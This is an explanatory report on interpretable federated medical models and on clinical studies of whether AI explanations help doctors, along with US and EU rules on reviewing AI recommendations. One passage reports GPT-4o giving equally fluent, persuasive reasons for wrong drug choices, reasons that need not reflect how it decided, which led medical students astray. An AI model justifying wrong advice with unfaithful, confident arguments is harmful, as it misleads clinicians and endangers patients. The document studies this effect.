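A prototype model classifies an image by how closely parts of it resemble examples that the model learned in training. *MyThisYourThat for interpretable identification of systematic bias in federated learning* adapts an existing network of this type, ProtoPNet, to a federation. The score for diagnosis $c$ is

$$\text{score}_c = \sum_j w_{cj}\; \max_{\text{patches } q}\; s\bigl(\lVert z_q - p_j \rVert^2\bigr)$$

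A network turns each patch of the image into a list of numbers, $z_q$. The prototype $p_j$ is a list of the same length, 128 numbers in this study. The function $s$ gives a higher value the closer the two lists are, and $w_{cj}$ is how much the prototype counts for or against the diagnosis. The software can then show the clinician which patch best matched each prototype.

Each hospital trains its own prototypes and sends them to the server with the network's other weights. The server averages them, counting each hospital equally, and sends the average back to the hospitals. In a second version, each hospital shares only the prototypes and the final weights $w$, and keeps the part of the network that processes the image on site.

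The researchers divided CheXpert, one hospital's public X-ray collection, among four simulated participants. They report balanced accuracy, which averages the share of sick patients and the share of healthy patients that the model classifies correctly, so random guessing would score about 50%.

| Training | Enlarged heart | Pleural effusion |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled data | 74.5% | 76.0% |
| One participant alone | 71.6% | 70.7% |
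| Federated, everything shared | 74.1% | 74.1% |
| Federated, only prototypes and final weights shared | 63.7% | 63.8% |

All four rows are prototype models, so the table shows how much federation reduces accuracy but not how much making a model readable does. The paper says that ProtoPNet was about as accurate as opaque networks at identifying bird species, but that doesn't establish that it would match them on X-rays.

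MyThisYourThat is mainly meant to find systematic bias in a participant's data. Each participant compares the patches of its own images that match its local prototypes with the patches that match the shared ones. A large difference suggests that its data, or another participant's, are biased.

In one test, the researchers added a small red emoji to one participant's X-rays of enlarged hearts. That participant's local model was 100% accurate on its own marked images but 50% accurate on the other participants' normal images. Its local prototypes matched the emoji, while the shared prototypes matched the heart, so the participant could have noticed the bias.

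The other three participants saw almost no difference, because their local prototypes also matched the heart. The prototypes looked medically sensible, yet the shared model's accuracy on these participants' images was only 55.9%, hardly better than guessing. The researchers note that the warning sign in such a case would be a drop in accuracy compared with the local model.

Their more realistic test used chest drains, tubes that doctors insert to remove fluid from around the lungs. They replaced one participant's images of pleural effusion with X-rays that showed drains. The shared prototypes then matched the upper chest, where many of the drains were, instead of the bottom of the lungs, where fluid collects. The three unbiased participants could see that the shared prototypes differed from their local ones. The biased participant would have had more trouble, because its local prototypes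 matched the upper chest too. The shared model's accuracy was about 50% for every participant.

In both tests, the comparison revealed the bias to only some participants, so hospitals would have to tell each other what they see. Sharing less of the network gives an attacker less information to reconstruct patients' images from, but the researchers found that it also makes the differences between prototypes smaller and the bias harder to spot. They recommend that experts inspect the prototypes, but none did so in the study. They also write that a prospective study in a real clinical setting is strictly necessary.

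### When the prototype comes from another hospital's patient

Bektaş and Gönen say prototypes should preferably be real patients, so that a clinician can look at their medical records. But in a federation, a clinician at Hospital C usually has no right to see the records at Hospital A.

MyThisYourThat avoids the problem by showing each hospital the closest match among its own images, so no image has to leave Hospital A. If a shared prototype represents fluid at the bottom of the lung, the clinician at Hospital C sees one of C's patients with fluid there. But the match may be poor if the prototype represents a rare tumour that A's patients had and Hospital C has never treated. The software will still pick something from C's images, perhaps a rib or a harmless scar, and the clinician might reject a correct diagnosis because the example looks irrelevant. The software should therefore show how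 close the match is, and show no example if the match is too poor.

A shared prototype may also not correspond to any patient. Suppose each prototype had two numbers instead of 128. If a prototype at Hospital A is (0, 4) and represents fluid, and the prototype in the same position at Hospital B is (4, 0) and represents a drain, their average is (2, 2), which might resemble neither. Starting every hospital from the same model makes prototypes in the same position more likely to stay similar, but doesn't guarantee it.

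The second version of MyThisYourThat replaces each shared prototype with the nearest patch from the hospital's own training images, so it can always show an image from a real local patient. This version was only about 64% accurate. The researchers suspect that sharing only part of the network caused the lower accuracy, but they did not test the effect of the replacement separately. Hospitals might do better to illustrate the shared prototypes with a small set of images from patients who have agreed to let other hospitals see them.

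### What the structure cannot explain

In Rudin's New York example, her team improved accuracy by reading a model, noticing something odd, opening the data to find the cause, and training again. A federation limits this process because each hospital can open only its own data, even though anyone can read the shared model.

Readable models reduce inference opacity but leave federation opacity almost unchanged. The sepsis formula did not show that Hospital A had filled in lactate values for untested patients. A flat age curve doesn't show that chemotherapy patients at Hospital B cancelled out the pattern at Hospital A, and a 39% chance of consolidation doesn't show that two groups of radiologists use different definitions.

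Readable models make it easier to decide what to ask. A radiologist who sees the shared prototypes for pleural effusion match the upper chest may well suspect that they are picking up chest drains. The hospitals can then run a federated query to count the X-rays labelled with pleural effusion that show a drain. If nobody recorded the drains, staff at each hospital will have to look through the images themselves.

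## What clinicians do with explanations

A readable model or a SHAP chart gives the clinician at Hospital C more information than a risk of 60% alone, but it helps her patient only if it leads to a better decision. Researchers have tested whether explanations improve decisions with hundreds of clinicians, mostly using written cases or images. Explanations helped in some experiments and had no effect or made decisions worse in others, often depending on whether the AI's advice was right.

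### Appropriate reliance and over-reliance

A clinician relies on a model appropriately if she follows its correct recommendations and overrules its incorrect ones. Following incorrect recommendations is over-reliance, and overruling correct ones is under-reliance. A common cause of over-reliance is automation bias, which *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* defines as the uncritical acceptance of automated output.

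Overall accuracy can hide over-reliance. In a hypothetical example, a clinician makes 100 yes-or-no decisions with a model's advice, and explanations make her more likely to follow it.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice that she follows | 80% | 90% |
| Wrong advice that she follows | 40% | 70% |
| Correct decisions if the model is right 80 times | 76 | 78 |
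| Correct decisions if the model is right 50 times | 70 | 60 |

With the better model, the clinician's accuracy rises slightly, although she now follows most of the wrong advice. With the worse model, she makes ten fewer correct decisions because of the same explanations. An experiment on appropriate reliance therefore has to include wrong advice and report the results for it separately.

Ratings of trust or satisfaction can't replace such a test, because a clinician who trusts a model more may follow more of its correct advice, more of its wrong advice, or both. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), explanations significantly increased clinicians' trust in the system and confidence in their diagnoses, but the increase in their accuracy was not statistically significant. Lower trust can be a good result when the AI's advice is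 wrong, and the review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* notes that explanations sometimes reduced trust in such cases.

### Heatmaps for biased models, charts for sepsis treatment

Regulators have called for explanations partly because they might help clinicians catch a faulty model. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Without AI, they were 73.0% accurate. The researchers then showed them predictions from a standard model and from deliberately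 biased ones, and gave about half the participants heatmaps as explanations.

| Model | Change in accuracy without heatmaps | Change with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

One biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heatmaps showed that the biased models were using irrelevant features such as low bone density. But a clinician will take a heatmap over the bones as a warning only if they realise that the model may be estimating the patient's age.

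The biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points, and the heatmaps reduced that loss by 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The heatmaps may have had no effect or prevented more than half of the loss, but they didn't fully restore the clinicians' accuracy.

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues asked 24 intensive care clinicians to decide whether four real patients with sepsis needed more or less intravenous fluid and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. Each clinician decided one case without AI, one with a written recommendation, one with a written recommendation and a SHAP chart, and one with a ranking of alternative treatments.

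The clinicians rated the AI 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale when they saw the SHAP chart than when they saw the text alone, and they said it increased their confidence more. But they chose the same treatment as the AI about 42% of the time whichever format they saw, compared with 33% when they hadn't seen its recommendation.

Half the clinicians accepted some parts of a recommendation and rejected others, such as giving the fluids but not the vasopressor. A measure that counts only agreement and disagreement does not capture this. The SHAP chart also made the recommendation harder for some of them to understand. One had assumed that it depended on the pressure in a large vein near the heart, found that it depended on a blood test for urea, and spent extra effort guessing where the recommendation came from.

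This study can't show whether anyone relied on the AI appropriately, because nobody knows the best treatment for these patients. The researchers also picked cases in which the AI disagreed with what clinicians usually do. Everyone saw the formats in the same order, so practice gained along the way may explain some of the differences in the ratings.

### Experiments in which explanations helped

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists diagnosed skin lesions with the help of an AI system. Their balanced accuracy was 79.9% when they saw only its predictions and 82.7% when they also saw explanations. With explanations, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. In the study's 2024 preprint, the gain did not correlate with experience.

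*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) cites a study by Senoner and colleagues whose result comes closest to the definition of appropriate reliance. Showing experts which parts of an image had influenced the AI made them more likely both to follow its accurate predictions and to overrule its wrong ones.

Other positive results are harder to interpret. A press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) compares explanations of the case at hand with general descriptions of how the AI works. When the advice was correct, doctors were 92.8% accurate with case explanations and 85.3% accurate with general descriptions. Doctors given case explanations were also more likely to agree with the AI and decided faster, which is an advantage only if the advice is right.

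*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only correct advice, which it acknowledges as a limitation. A participant who followed every recommendation without reading the explanations would have got every case right.

A prediction alone may also provide most of the benefit. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate without AI, 87.7% with its predictions, and 88.5% with predictions and heatmaps. The gain from adding heatmaps was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias.

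The scoping review on AI-assisted decisions found 13 studies of explanations and performance. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. The count leaves out the size of each effect and combines very different kinds of explanation, so it doesn't show how likely a particular explanation is to help.

### When the AI gives good reasons for a wrong answer

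*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports results for right and wrong advice separately. In the study, 257 medical students in China each read 15 cases and had to choose the best of five drugs. They divided 100 points among the drugs, saw advice from the language model GPT-4o, and then divided the points again. About half also saw the model's reasons. GPT-4o was right in 73.4% of cases, while the students had averaged 61.7% on a test beforehand.

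Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when the advice was wrong, for an overall gain of about 3.3 points with this model. Explanations from a model that was right 44% of the time would have almost no overall effect, because 0.44 × 6.3 is about equal to 0.56 × 4.9. Another version of the paper by Khanna and colleagues gives 4.3 and 4.6 points instead, which would reduce the overall gain to about 1.9 points and raise the break-even point to 52%.

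GPT-4o wrote equally fluent reasons for right and wrong answers, and the students often treated fluency as a sign of accuracy. When they saw explanations, they changed their answers as if the model were 88% accurate when it was right and 79% accurate when it was wrong. They could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but still trusted the bad advice too much. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* calls this kind of problem the "white box paradox".

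When the advice was wrong, explanations lowered accuracy by 3.1 points if the model recommended a single drug and by 6.6 points if it showed its uncertainty by giving probabilities for its top two. Explanations also worked out badly for the more capable students who were suitably unsure of themselves, raising their accuracy by 3.6 points when the model was right but lowering it by 12.4 points when it was wrong.

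The paper calls its participants physicians, but practising doctors might have noticed more of the mistakes. The explanations also differed from SHAP scores or heatmaps, because GPT-4o wrote a medical argument for its choice, which need not describe how it made that choice. The experiment therefore shows how persuasive a plausible argument can be, whether or not it is faithful to the model.

Khanna and colleagues suggest showing explanations only when the AI is very confident. This could backfire if the model is confident for the wrong reasons. For a patient at Hospital C with a lactate of 8.0, the shared sepsis model predicts a risk of 92%, but the risk is 52% with Hospital C's own lactate weight. The rule would hide the explanation for the patient with a predicted risk of 60% but show it for the patient whose risk the model overestimates most.

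### Can doctors resist bad advice?

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 153 practising primary care physicians to diagnose skin diseases from photographs, 12 cases each, by typing in their own answers. The AI was right in about 79% of cases. Depending on their group, the physicians saw its prediction and confidence alone or with a heatmap, similar images or an explanation written by a language model. The figures here come from the preprint; *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026 under a new title, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

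Without AI, the doctors' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. The prediction alone raised this by 25.8 points and the written explanation by 17.7. The difference between the two was not statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that written explanations made doctors less accurate than the prediction alone did. Wrong advice hardly changed the doctors' accuracy in any group. Xu and colleagues also tested 623 members of the public on the simpler task of distinguishing melanoma from harmless moles. Wrong advice with a written explanation lowered their accuracy by 21.1 points, but the two results aren't directly comparable because the tasks were so different.

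In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu told Zewe that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their own training, so they catch bad explanations. This is plausible, but another possible interpretation is that accuracy had little room to fall from a baseline of 11.5%. A doctor who would have given a wrong diagnosis anyway loses no accuracy by copying the AI's wrong diagnosis.

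The study's measure of deference has a similar weakness. Xu and colleagues called participants deferential if they were right only when the AI was right. Suppose a doctor ignores the AI, has an 11.5% chance of getting each case right, and sees two cases with wrong advice. She will miss both 78% of the time (0.885 × 0.885) and usually count as deferential. The researchers found fewer deferential participants among the doctors than among 320 medical students who did the same task, but that difference could partly reflect skill in dermatology instead of resistance to the AI.

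Other doctors have been easier to mislead. *Investigating physician trust in AI systems* describes an experiment in which radiologists, internists and emergency physicians received advice about chest X-rays. Wrong advice influenced all three groups, whether the researchers said it came from an AI or a radiologist.

Xu and colleagues found one benefit of written explanations. Doctors who saw them were better at judging whether their own diagnoses were right. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.494, compared with 0.084 without AI. A doctor who knows when she might be wrong can order a test or ask a colleague.

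Among doctors given written explanations, the share who were deferential was 19 points higher when they saw the AI's advice before making their own diagnosis, although the order made no significant difference to final accuracy. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. This could work for a scan that is waiting for a report, but it is harder with a sepsis alert, which may be the first reason a clinician has to think about sepsis.

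### The dispute over whether medicine needs explanations

In 2021, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam called current approaches to explainable AI in health care a false hope. They accept that explanations can help people examine a model's general behaviour, but not that explanations can support decisions about individual patients. Their reason, as Cinà, Röber and colleagues summarise it in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (2025), is that users often can't tell whether an explanation makes sense for the patient in front of them, so they fall back on intuition.

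The philosopher Alex John London points out that doctors already use treatments whose mechanisms nobody fully understands, such as lithium for bipolar disorder, because trials have shown that they work. He argues that a model that has passed equally good tests doesn't need to be explainable, and that insisting on explanations could deprive patients of a more accurate model. Cinà and colleagues attribute a similar comparison with drugs to McCoy and colleagues.

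Cinà and colleagues reply that hospitals don't have to choose between testing a model and explaining it. They also point out that medicine expects users to understand some of its tools. For example, only specialists may operate radiography machines, because the machines can fail in ways that the operator has to control. AI can likewise fail when its input data change or when it has learned a misleading pattern. Clinicians can't tell from a trial's good average results whether the model is failing for a particular patient. Cinà and colleagues worry that clinicians who can't question a model will merely carry out its instructions. Cinà worked part-time for Pacmed, a medical AI company, during the research.

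Their answer to Ghassemi and colleagues depends on the type of data. A heatmap over a kidney doesn't show whether the model recognised the kidney or something else in the same place. But a high glucose value in a patient's record has a clear meaning, so a clinician can judge whether it is a sensible reason for a warning. This fits the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, in which heatmaps gave little protection, and the sepsis example, in which a recent seizure would be a good reason to discount the patient's lactate. However, when Sivaraman and colleagues tested an explanation based on record values, it had no clear effect on decisions.

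*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* argues that an explanation can be useful without reproducing the model's exact reasoning. Human experts also give biased explanations that encourage overconfidence, and medicine relies on them anyway. Khanna and colleagues point out, however, that people tend to hesitate and hedge when they are unsure. This warns the listener, whereas a language model may sound equally certain whether it is right or wrong.

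Clinicians may want evidence they can check themselves more than an account of how a model works. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) followed the development of a system that estimates the risk of cerebral palsy from videos. The developers first showed clinicians only the predictions, to find out what they would ask. They expected questions about how the model worked, but the clinicians wanted something they could compare with their own judgement. The developers then considered marking the parts of the video that suggested a higher risk, so that clinicians could watch them again.

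Even so, a clinician who stays in control will not always improve the result. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined the results of earlier studies and found that clinicians working with a language model did not always outperform the model alone. The review covers AI assistance in general, not explanations, but it shows that overruling a model can also make the result worse.

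### Does the comparison with drugs work for a federated model?

London's argument is most convincing for a treatment that stays the same. A lithium tablet has the same composition in every hospital and will next year, so a good trial remains useful for a long time. A federated model may change whenever the hospitals retrain it. If they retrained it every three months and a trial took a year, the results would describe a version no longer in use.

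The same model can also perform differently at different hospitals. The sepsis alerts might do well in a trial at Hospital A, where a high lactate reflects the doctors' own suspicions, and still overestimate the risk at Hospital C. Drugs also vary in their effects, for example in patients with poor kidney function, but doctors can test for that. They could not learn how Hospital A orders its lactate tests by examining a patient at Hospital C.

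A commercial product has had a similar fault. *Beyond Explainability*, an opinion piece by Hackstadt, a computer science student, describes a 2021 investigation of the Epic sepsis model. The model performed worse than the company had claimed, and it relied partly on signs that clinicians already suspected sepsis, such as an order for a diagnostic test.

The reliability of explanations can also differ between hospitals. *A multi-institutional study using artificial intelligence to provide reliable and fair feedback* examined a system that rates surgeons' skill and explains its ratings. The researchers trained it at the University of Southern California and compared how reliable its explanations were for two groups of surgeons, divided by the size of the prostates they operated on. On a measure with a maximum of 1, the explanations scored about 0.54 for one group and 0.47 for the other at that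 university, 0.63 for both at a second hospital, and 0.58 and 0.63 at a third. The group that received the more reliable explanations at the university received the less reliable ones at the third hospital.

All this undermines the idea that a single trial is enough, but it doesn't show that explanations would catch what a trial misses. In the sepsis example, SHAP gave lactate a normal-looking score, and Hospital C found the problem by counting how many of its own patients had sepsis. London could accept these points about retraining and differences between hospitals and just ask for more frequent testing at each hospital.

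Testing is less helpful for a decision that has to be made about one patient now. Doctors don't need to know how lithium works to prescribe it, but they measure its level in the patient's blood to see whether the dose is becoming dangerous. A clinician who receives a sepsis alert has no equally direct check, since blood cultures usually take a day or more. Knowing that the alert was based mainly on lactate gives her something to investigate in the meantime. This is a reason to provide explanations that clinicians can check against the patient, but not a reason to replace testing with them.

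### Applying the results to federated models

None of the experiments described in this section tested explanations from a federated model, so applying their results to federated models is an extrapolation. In the federated chest X-ray study by Serrano and colleagues, the eight radiologists rated the model's written reports, but those ratings don't show whether they would have followed its advice.

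The finding that explanations can make wrong advice more persuasive probably applies to models trained across hospitals, because a clinician reads the same words or sees the same heatmap wherever the model was trained. The size of the effect is much less certain, and the same explanations could help at one hospital and harm at another. Suppose the figures from Khanna and colleagues applied to sepsis alerts, and the estimate of 60% was accurate at Hospital A. Explanations would then raise accuracy at Hospital A by 1.8 points (0.60 × 6.3 − 0.40 × 4.9). At Hospital C, where only 38% of such alerts are right, they would lower it by 0.6 points.

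It is also unclear how clinicians would respond if the software gave lactate as the main reason at Hospital A and respiratory rate at Hospital C. They might conclude from the difference that the model was unreliable, or each might prefer the reason that matched what they already suspected. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning clinicians to one explanation or the other for the same alerts, including some false alarms, and recording their decisions before and after they saw the explanation. They could also replace some explanations with false ones to check whether clinicians were reading them. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* did this in ten cases by shuffling the reasons for an insulin dose without telling the doctors.

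## What a reviewer needs in order to judge a recommendation

A recommendation is reviewable if the person responsible for acting on it has enough information to check it, challenge it and, if necessary, override it. This takes much less than a full reconstruction of the model's reasoning. The clinician at Hospital C could reject the sepsis alert without following the model's arithmetic, because her patient had just had a seizure and only 38 of the last 100 such alerts at her hospital were right.

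Clinicians, hospital safety committees and regulators make different decisions about a model, so they need different facts. A clinician has a few minutes to decide whether to act on an alert for one patient, and she overrides the model by not acting. Her hospital's safety committee has weeks to decide whether the hospital should use the model and at what threshold. A regulator decides whether a developer may put the model on the market, and can demand evidence that the other two could not get. If Hospital A measured lactate in only 400 of its 6,000 patients, the clinician can do little with that fact at the bedside, but the committee might have rejected the model because of it.

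A committee also has to decide how closely to review each project. In the framework by Bottomly and colleagues, high-risk projects get several levels of review and low-risk ones get an expedited review. Linear models count as low-risk for complexity, while any model that directly affects patient care counts as high-risk for context. The sepsis formula fits both descriptions, and its lactate weight is a good reason not to expedite the review of a model just because it is simple.

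### When US law expects the clinician to check the software

In the United States, whether a clinician can review a recommendation helps to determine whether the software is a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took some decision support software out of the legal definition of a device. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
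2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets these conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), last updated on 29 January 2026 and transcribed by the consultancy Innolitics in *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026). For the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended use and patients, the inputs and how to obtain them, and, in plain language, how the developers built and validated the algorithm. It also recommends that the output identify any missing, corrupted or unexpected values in the patient's data.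 The guidance is not binding, and developers may meet the condition in other ways.

A summary of the model's general approach can be enough, without a complete account of its reasoning, even if the software is complex or proprietary. But the description of the data has to let professionals judge whether the data represent their own patients, and the guidance lists collection sites among the relevant details.

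One of its examples closely resembles a federation. The software suggests follow-up after a mammogram, and its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. It fails the fourth condition because users can't tell which inputs it considers, how the cases were distributed among the sites, or which variables mattered most for the recommendation. A federation could easily show the distribution of cases by publishing each hospital's patient count.

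The sepsis alert fails for a different reason. One of the FDA's examples of a device is software that detects a life-threatening condition "such as stroke or sepsis" and alerts a professional. Such software gives a specific diagnostic output and supports a time-critical decision, and the FDA considers a professional who must act urgently unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. The three-number formula would therefore be a device even if the screen showed every step of the calculation. In its guidance, the FDA applies the same distinction to a model that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. It doesn't intend to enforce device requirements for that model, but it would for one that predicted an event in the next 24 hours.

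A National Law Review analysis of the 6 January 2026 version found that the FDA had removed most of the wording under which time-critical software automatically failed the third condition. Urgency still counts under the fourth condition, so the change doesn't help developers of sepsis alerts.

Software that fails a condition is still legal, but its developer has to meet the requirements for medical devices, which for many products include FDA clearance or approval before sale. In effect, the regulator's review replaces the one the clinician can't do, and the FDA can clear a network that nobody can explain if the evidence shows that it is safe and effective. The developer of a network trained across hospitals would need evidence from several of them, so federation opacity is a problem for the regulator too. Retraining adds more work, but a developer can ask the FDA to authorise a plan for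 specified changes in advance. A plan that covers quarterly retraining at three hospitals might not cover a fourth hospital that uses different laboratory equipment.

### The end of the federal "nutrition label"

Until recently, US hospitals could expect some information about training data under a second set of federal rules. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies the software that hospitals use for patient records. A rule called HTI-1 required certified software that offered a predictive tool to give users 31 facts about the tool, known as source attributes. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these included who built and paid for the tool, the data it learned from, how well it performed, and how the developer would maintain it. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) also mentions descriptions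 of the training and test data.

ONC is now abolishing the requirement. Its rule *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), known as HTI-5, appeared in the Federal Register on 28 October 2026 and takes effect on 28 December. According to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026), the rule removes the duties to support source attributes, let users see and change them, and manage the risks of predictive tools. ONC made the change partly because developers said most clinical users did not engage with the information.

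That may be true, but the safety committee had more use for the label than a bedside clinician did. The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the requirement, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*, and the California Attorney General (2026) compared the label to the nutrition information on food. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports that hospitals and clinicians also objected that removing the label would leave them to vet AI tools themselves, and that ONC may return to AI oversight in a later rule.

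Hospitals can still ask for the same facts in their contracts. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) advises them to review their agreements, because many capabilities will now depend on contracts and market expectations. During the consultation, some commenters warned that developers might charge extra for features the rule no longer requires. A hospital that helps train a model has more bargaining power than one that buys the finished model, since the developers need its data. FDA requirements and laws against discrimination still apply where they did before.

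A label on the training data might not have exposed the fault in the sepsis model. "10,000 patients from three hospitals, average lactate 1.4, no missing values" would have been accurate, but it would not have shown that software had filled in a lactate of 1.1 for 5,600 patients at Hospital A.

### European law: instructions, oversight and explanations

The European Union's AI Act regulates most medical AI through device law. Software is high-risk if it meets two conditions: it is a medical device or a safety component of one, and device law requires an outside body to assess it. Most software that informs diagnosis or treatment meets both under EU device rules, and the sepsis alert almost certainly would too.

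Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The provider, meaning whoever develops the system and puts it on the market or into service, must supply instructions that cover the system's intended purpose, accuracy and known risks. Where appropriate, the instructions must also cover performance for specific groups of patients and relevant information about the training data. The article requires information to explain the output only "where applicable", so a provider could argue that a well-documented opaque model complies.

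Article 14 comes closer to requiring reviewability. Under it, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. A nurse who has to telephone a distant specialist before dismissing an alert would struggle to override it, no matter how good the on-screen explanation is.

These duties don't yet apply to the sepsis alert. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, until 2 August 2028. In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act under which most of these duties would apply to them only through later device rules. The existing device regulation applies in the meantime.

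Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation, but it doesn't cover most medical devices. It applies when an organisation bases a decision about someone on a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful. That person can then ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Medical devices are classed as high-risk under a different annex, so the patient at Hospital C doesn't have this right merely because a device raised the alert. But Annex III lists systems for triaging emergency patients, so Article 86 might well apply to the same formula if the emergency department used the sepsis score to decide who sees a doctor first.

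Article 15 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, offers another route by letting people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how much the result would have changed with different data might be enough, but a complex formula or a description of every step would not. If the company claimed that the information was a trade secret, it had to submit it to the authority or court, which would weigh secrecy against her right to the information.

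The sepsis model could easily meet that standard. With her respiratory rate at 28, the patient's score reaches zero at a lactate of 2.2, because −2.5 + 0.5 × 2.2 + 1.4 = 0. The hospital could tell her that any lactate up to 2.2 would have meant no alert. For a neural network, staff could find a similar figure by changing one input at a time. Neither calculation needs another hospital's records, so federation is no obstacle to this right. However, the answer does not show whether those records were sound.

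It is doubtful that the patient could invoke the right, because it mainly concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, and at Hospital C a clinician decides on treatment. However, in the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, the court treated a credit score as an automated decision because the lender relied heavily on it. A patient might make the same argument about a ward where staff give antibiotics after every alert.

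### Facts a federation can supply

Laws in both places require somebody to describe the training data. Nobody in a federation has seen all of it, but most of the required facts are summaries that each hospital can prepare itself.

A reviewer needs to know at least how many patients each site contributed, the dates of their records, and the share of values for each input that were measured by staff rather than filled in by software. Hospitals can also summarise how the model behaves on their own patients. *Federated learning* (Horst, Loustalot and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could work between drug and device regulators, who would train a shared model to assess reports of serious incidents with medical devices. Each agency would calculate which device features most influence the model's predictions on its own data, then share a summary. Staff from the Swiss, Danish and US agencies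 tested a prototype of the shared model on synthetic data.

The summaries would have to stay separate because an average would hide differences such as the one between lactate's contributions at Hospitals A and C.

Label definitions are just as important and take almost no effort to write down. Horst and colleagues point out that one regulator may want to predict how badly an incident harmed a patient, while another wants to predict whether it will happen again. Hospitals that all use the word "sepsis" can differ as much in what they mean by it. A useful record gives each hospital's definition and the number of its patients who would be classified differently under a common definition.

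Performance for subgroups takes more care. Boutros (2026), in *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning*, warns that federated training can introduce unexpected imbalances in accuracy. Sensitivity is easy to combine across hospitals because it is a ratio of two counts, but the total can hide a poor result at one of them. Suppose the model detects sepsis in 18 of the 24 dialysis patients who have it at Hospital A, 9 of 12 at B and 1 of 4 at C. The combined sensitivity is 28 of 40, or 70%, which looks acceptable even though C's is only 25%. If the hospitals withhold results for groups of fewer than ten patients, C's result stays hidden unless A and B publish theirs alongside the total, which would let anyone calculate C's by subtraction.

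AUC is harder to combine because it compares pairs of sick and healthy patients, and in pooled data the two may come from different hospitals. Averaging the hospitals' AUCs leaves out pairs from different hospitals. If each hospital instead reported how many sick and healthy patients fall into each band of scores, anyone could closely estimate the AUC for the whole federation.

For each release, a version history should give the date, the hospitals that took part, the alert threshold, and the results at each site before and after the change. Without it, a committee may read test results for a model that its clinicians no longer use.

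Some facts are difficult for a federation to establish even if every hospital cooperates. In its mammography example, the FDA asks for details of whether the training and test data were independent. If Hospital A transferred a patient to Hospital C, her records could be in both A's training data and C's test data. The test would then overstate the model's performance, and neither hospital would notice. A cryptographic technique called private set intersection can count shared patients without revealing the hospitals' other patients, if both hospitals record a common identifier.

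Article 10 of the AI Act will also require training data to be, as far as possible, free of errors and complete. A provider that can't inspect the records has to rely on what each hospital reports about them. Horst and colleagues insist that local checks remain each participant's responsibility. That seems right, but it means a regulator reviews the hospitals' checks rather than the data.

### Testing a model without explaining it

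A hospital can learn a lot about a model by comparing its outputs with what happens to patients. In local validation, staff run the model on the hospital's own past records. They check its AUC and its calibration. One way to describe calibration is to fit

$$\text{log-odds of the observed risk} = a + b\,z$$

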